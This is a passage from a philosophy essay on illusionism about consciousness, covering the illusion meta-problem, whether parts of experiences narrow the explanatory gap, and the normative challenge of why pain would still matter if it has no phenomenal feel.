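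The stage trick doesn't explain why illusionism is so hard to believe, though. People can learn how the trick works and accept that the woman has a head, but most find it absurd to suppose that their own pains don't feel like anything. Chalmers reports that François Kammerer calls explaining this difficulty the "illusion meta-problem". In *The Illusion of Conscious Experience* (2021), Kammerer proposes that people think about experience using an inborn theory, in which being under an illusion means having an experience that misleads you. That idea easily fits a stick that looks bent in water. But an illusion of experience itself would seem to require an experience that misleads people about whether they have any, which sounds like a contradiction.

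Critics reply that it *is* a contradiction. John Searle argued that we can't distinguish appearance from reality in the case of consciousness, because the appearance is the reality. The objection can be set out like this:

1. If someone is under the illusion that her coffee has a felt taste, it seems to her that it does.
2. If something seems to her to be so, she is having an experience.
3. So she is having an experience, and illusionism is false.

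Illusionists reject the second step. When it seems to a chess player that he is losing, this is mostly a matter of what he is inclined to judge. Illusionists say that a felt taste seems real in a similar way, except that the brain's model of it is much richer than the player's judgement and persists even when someone stops believing it. Critics reply that this leaves out the important difference, which is that a pain seems to hurt in a way that a bad chess position doesn't. They think this difference is already an experience.

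Shabasson, an illusionist, quotes several realists who say that having an experience and knowing about it go together. Goff, for example, says that "all there is to a feeling is how it feels", and that someone who feels a pain knows how it feels. If this is completely true, the objection succeeds, but experiences can't have felt parts that nobody notices. People who believe in such parts need a weaker principle, that people may be wrong about many features of their experience but not about whether they have one at all. This is plausible, since someone can miscount the people in a crowd without being wrong that there is a crowd. But its defenders have to explain why introspection is so reliable about this one thing, and the illusionist will want a reason that a zombie couldn't also give.

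### Does finding parts narrow the gap?

Peressini separates two questions that people often treat as one in discussing the explanatory gap. The first is why a creature with a certain kind of brain has any experience at all. The second is why it has the particular experience it does, such as tasting bitterness and not sweetness. He thinks the first question is more basic, because we can't ask why an experience is bitter unless there is an experience. Tom McClelland, whom he cites, thinks one of the questions might be easy even if the other is hard.

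Some people think there is a gap because qualities such as bitterness seem simple, which leaves a theory nothing to reconstruct. Churchland replied that they might have parts nobody has noticed. Suppose he is right about the taste of coffee, and that it consists of bitterness, sourness and a roasted aroma. A theory could then explain quite a lot about it:

- Coffee tastes flat to someone with a blocked nose because the aroma is missing.
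- It tastes a little like burnt toast because both have the roasted part.
- Milk changes the taste without making it unrecognisable, because it affects some parts more than others.

If experiences had parts, a theory of them would also leave fewer facts unexplained. Suppose that a thousand drinks get their tastes from twelve basic qualities in different proportions. Instead of a thousand unexplained links between brain states and tastes, the theory would need only twelve, plus a rule for how the basic qualities combine. Chemists made a similar advance when they explained millions of substances as combinations of about a hundred elements.

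The links to the twelve basic qualities would still be unexplained, so we wouldn't yet know why the coffee tastes of anything. If the parts of a taste are themselves felt qualities, we have to explain why sourness, for example, feels the way it does. If they aren't, we have to explain how parts that feel like nothing combine into a taste that is felt.

Chalmers claims more generally that physical science explains only structure and dynamics, meaning how things are arranged and how they change, and that experience remains unexplained after scientists have explained both. On his view, if neuroscientists find structure in the taste of coffee, they have more to explain and can explain much of it, but they still haven't explained how the taste feels.

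Peressini objects that this makes the gap permanent by definition. If "experience" just means whatever structure leaves out, no discovery about structure could explain it. He accepts that there is a gap now, but thinks only research will show whether it lasts. His position is fair to both sides, because nobody has either shown that the feel of coffee is more than structure or explained it in terms of structure.

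Finding parts in an experience helps explain why it has the character it has, but does little to explain why there is any experience. A professional coffee taster can say why one coffee differs from another, and can pick out a sour part that most drinkers miss. If qualities were puzzling only because they seem simple, she should find taste less mysterious than other people do. But it is hard to see why her skill would make her any less puzzled that coffee tastes of something.

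### Would pain still matter?

Dentists use anaesthetics because drilling hurts. Most people would say that the pain is bad because of how it feels, and many would say that this matters more than anything else about it. Illusionists hold that pain has no phenomenal feel, so they need to explain what bad thing the anaesthetic prevents.

Kammerer called this the "normative challenge" in a 2019 paper. If illusionists accept that the badness of pain depends on its phenomenal feel, they seem to have to say that no pain was ever bad in the way people thought, which would change ethics a great deal. If they deny this, they need to explain what else makes pain bad and why nearly everyone has got it wrong. Kammerer, who is an illusionist, thought that illusionists needed to answer the challenge, but he didn't think it showed that illusionism was false.

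Peter Carruthers had already offered one possible answer while writing about whether animals can suffer. He had argued that the harm in a pain is that the creature wants it to stop and it doesn't. A creature could have that unsatisfied desire without phenomenal consciousness. In *Suffering without Subjectivity*, Carruthers conceded that this was an extremely thin kind of harm, since the creature wouldn't even feel disappointed. He looked for another way to show that creatures without phenomenal consciousness could suffer harms that deserve sympathy.

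An example from Derek Parfit suggests that frustrated desires might not be enough to explain why pain is bad. You meet a stranger who is ill, and you want her to recover. She does, but you never hear of it, and your life doesn't seem to have gone any better because your desire was satisfied. Similarly, if she had died without your knowing, your desire would have been frustrated, but it doesn't seem that you would have been harmed. Someone who follows Carruthers could answer that a desire to be rid of a pain is different, because it takes over a creature's attention and stops the creature from doing anything else. This is a better account of why pain is bad, though a critic will say that such a state matters only if it feels like something to be in it.

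The wounded soldier's case fits both accounts. Even people who say he has pain during the battle would probably agree that he isn't suffering from it yet. A believer in felt qualities can say this is because he doesn't feel the pain, and Carruthers can say it is because he doesn't want it to stop. Patients with pain asymbolia are a slightly better test, since they reportedly recognise pain but hardly react to it. If they do feel it and don't mind it, then a painful sensation isn't enough for suffering, and minding it is at least part of what matters. But minding a pain may also have a felt quality, so these patients don't show that suffering could exist without one.

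In *Ethics Without Sentience* (2022), Kammerer went further and argued that if materialism is true, phenomenal consciousness probably has no special moral importance, even if it exists. People think it does because introspection makes it seem unlike anything else in nature. If it is one kind of physical process among others, he thinks the difference between creatures with and without it is unlikely to matter as much as they suppose. A materialist who believes in the minimal concept can resist this. Water is one chemical among others, but having it matters a great deal to someone who is thirsty. Similarly, pain might matter because of what it is like for the person in pain, whatever it is made of.

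So the normative challenge applies only to people who deny that pain feels like anything. Someone can reject the intrinsic concept of qualia, or follow Mandik's recommendation to stop using the word, and still say that drilling hurts and that this is why the dentist should use an anaesthetic.
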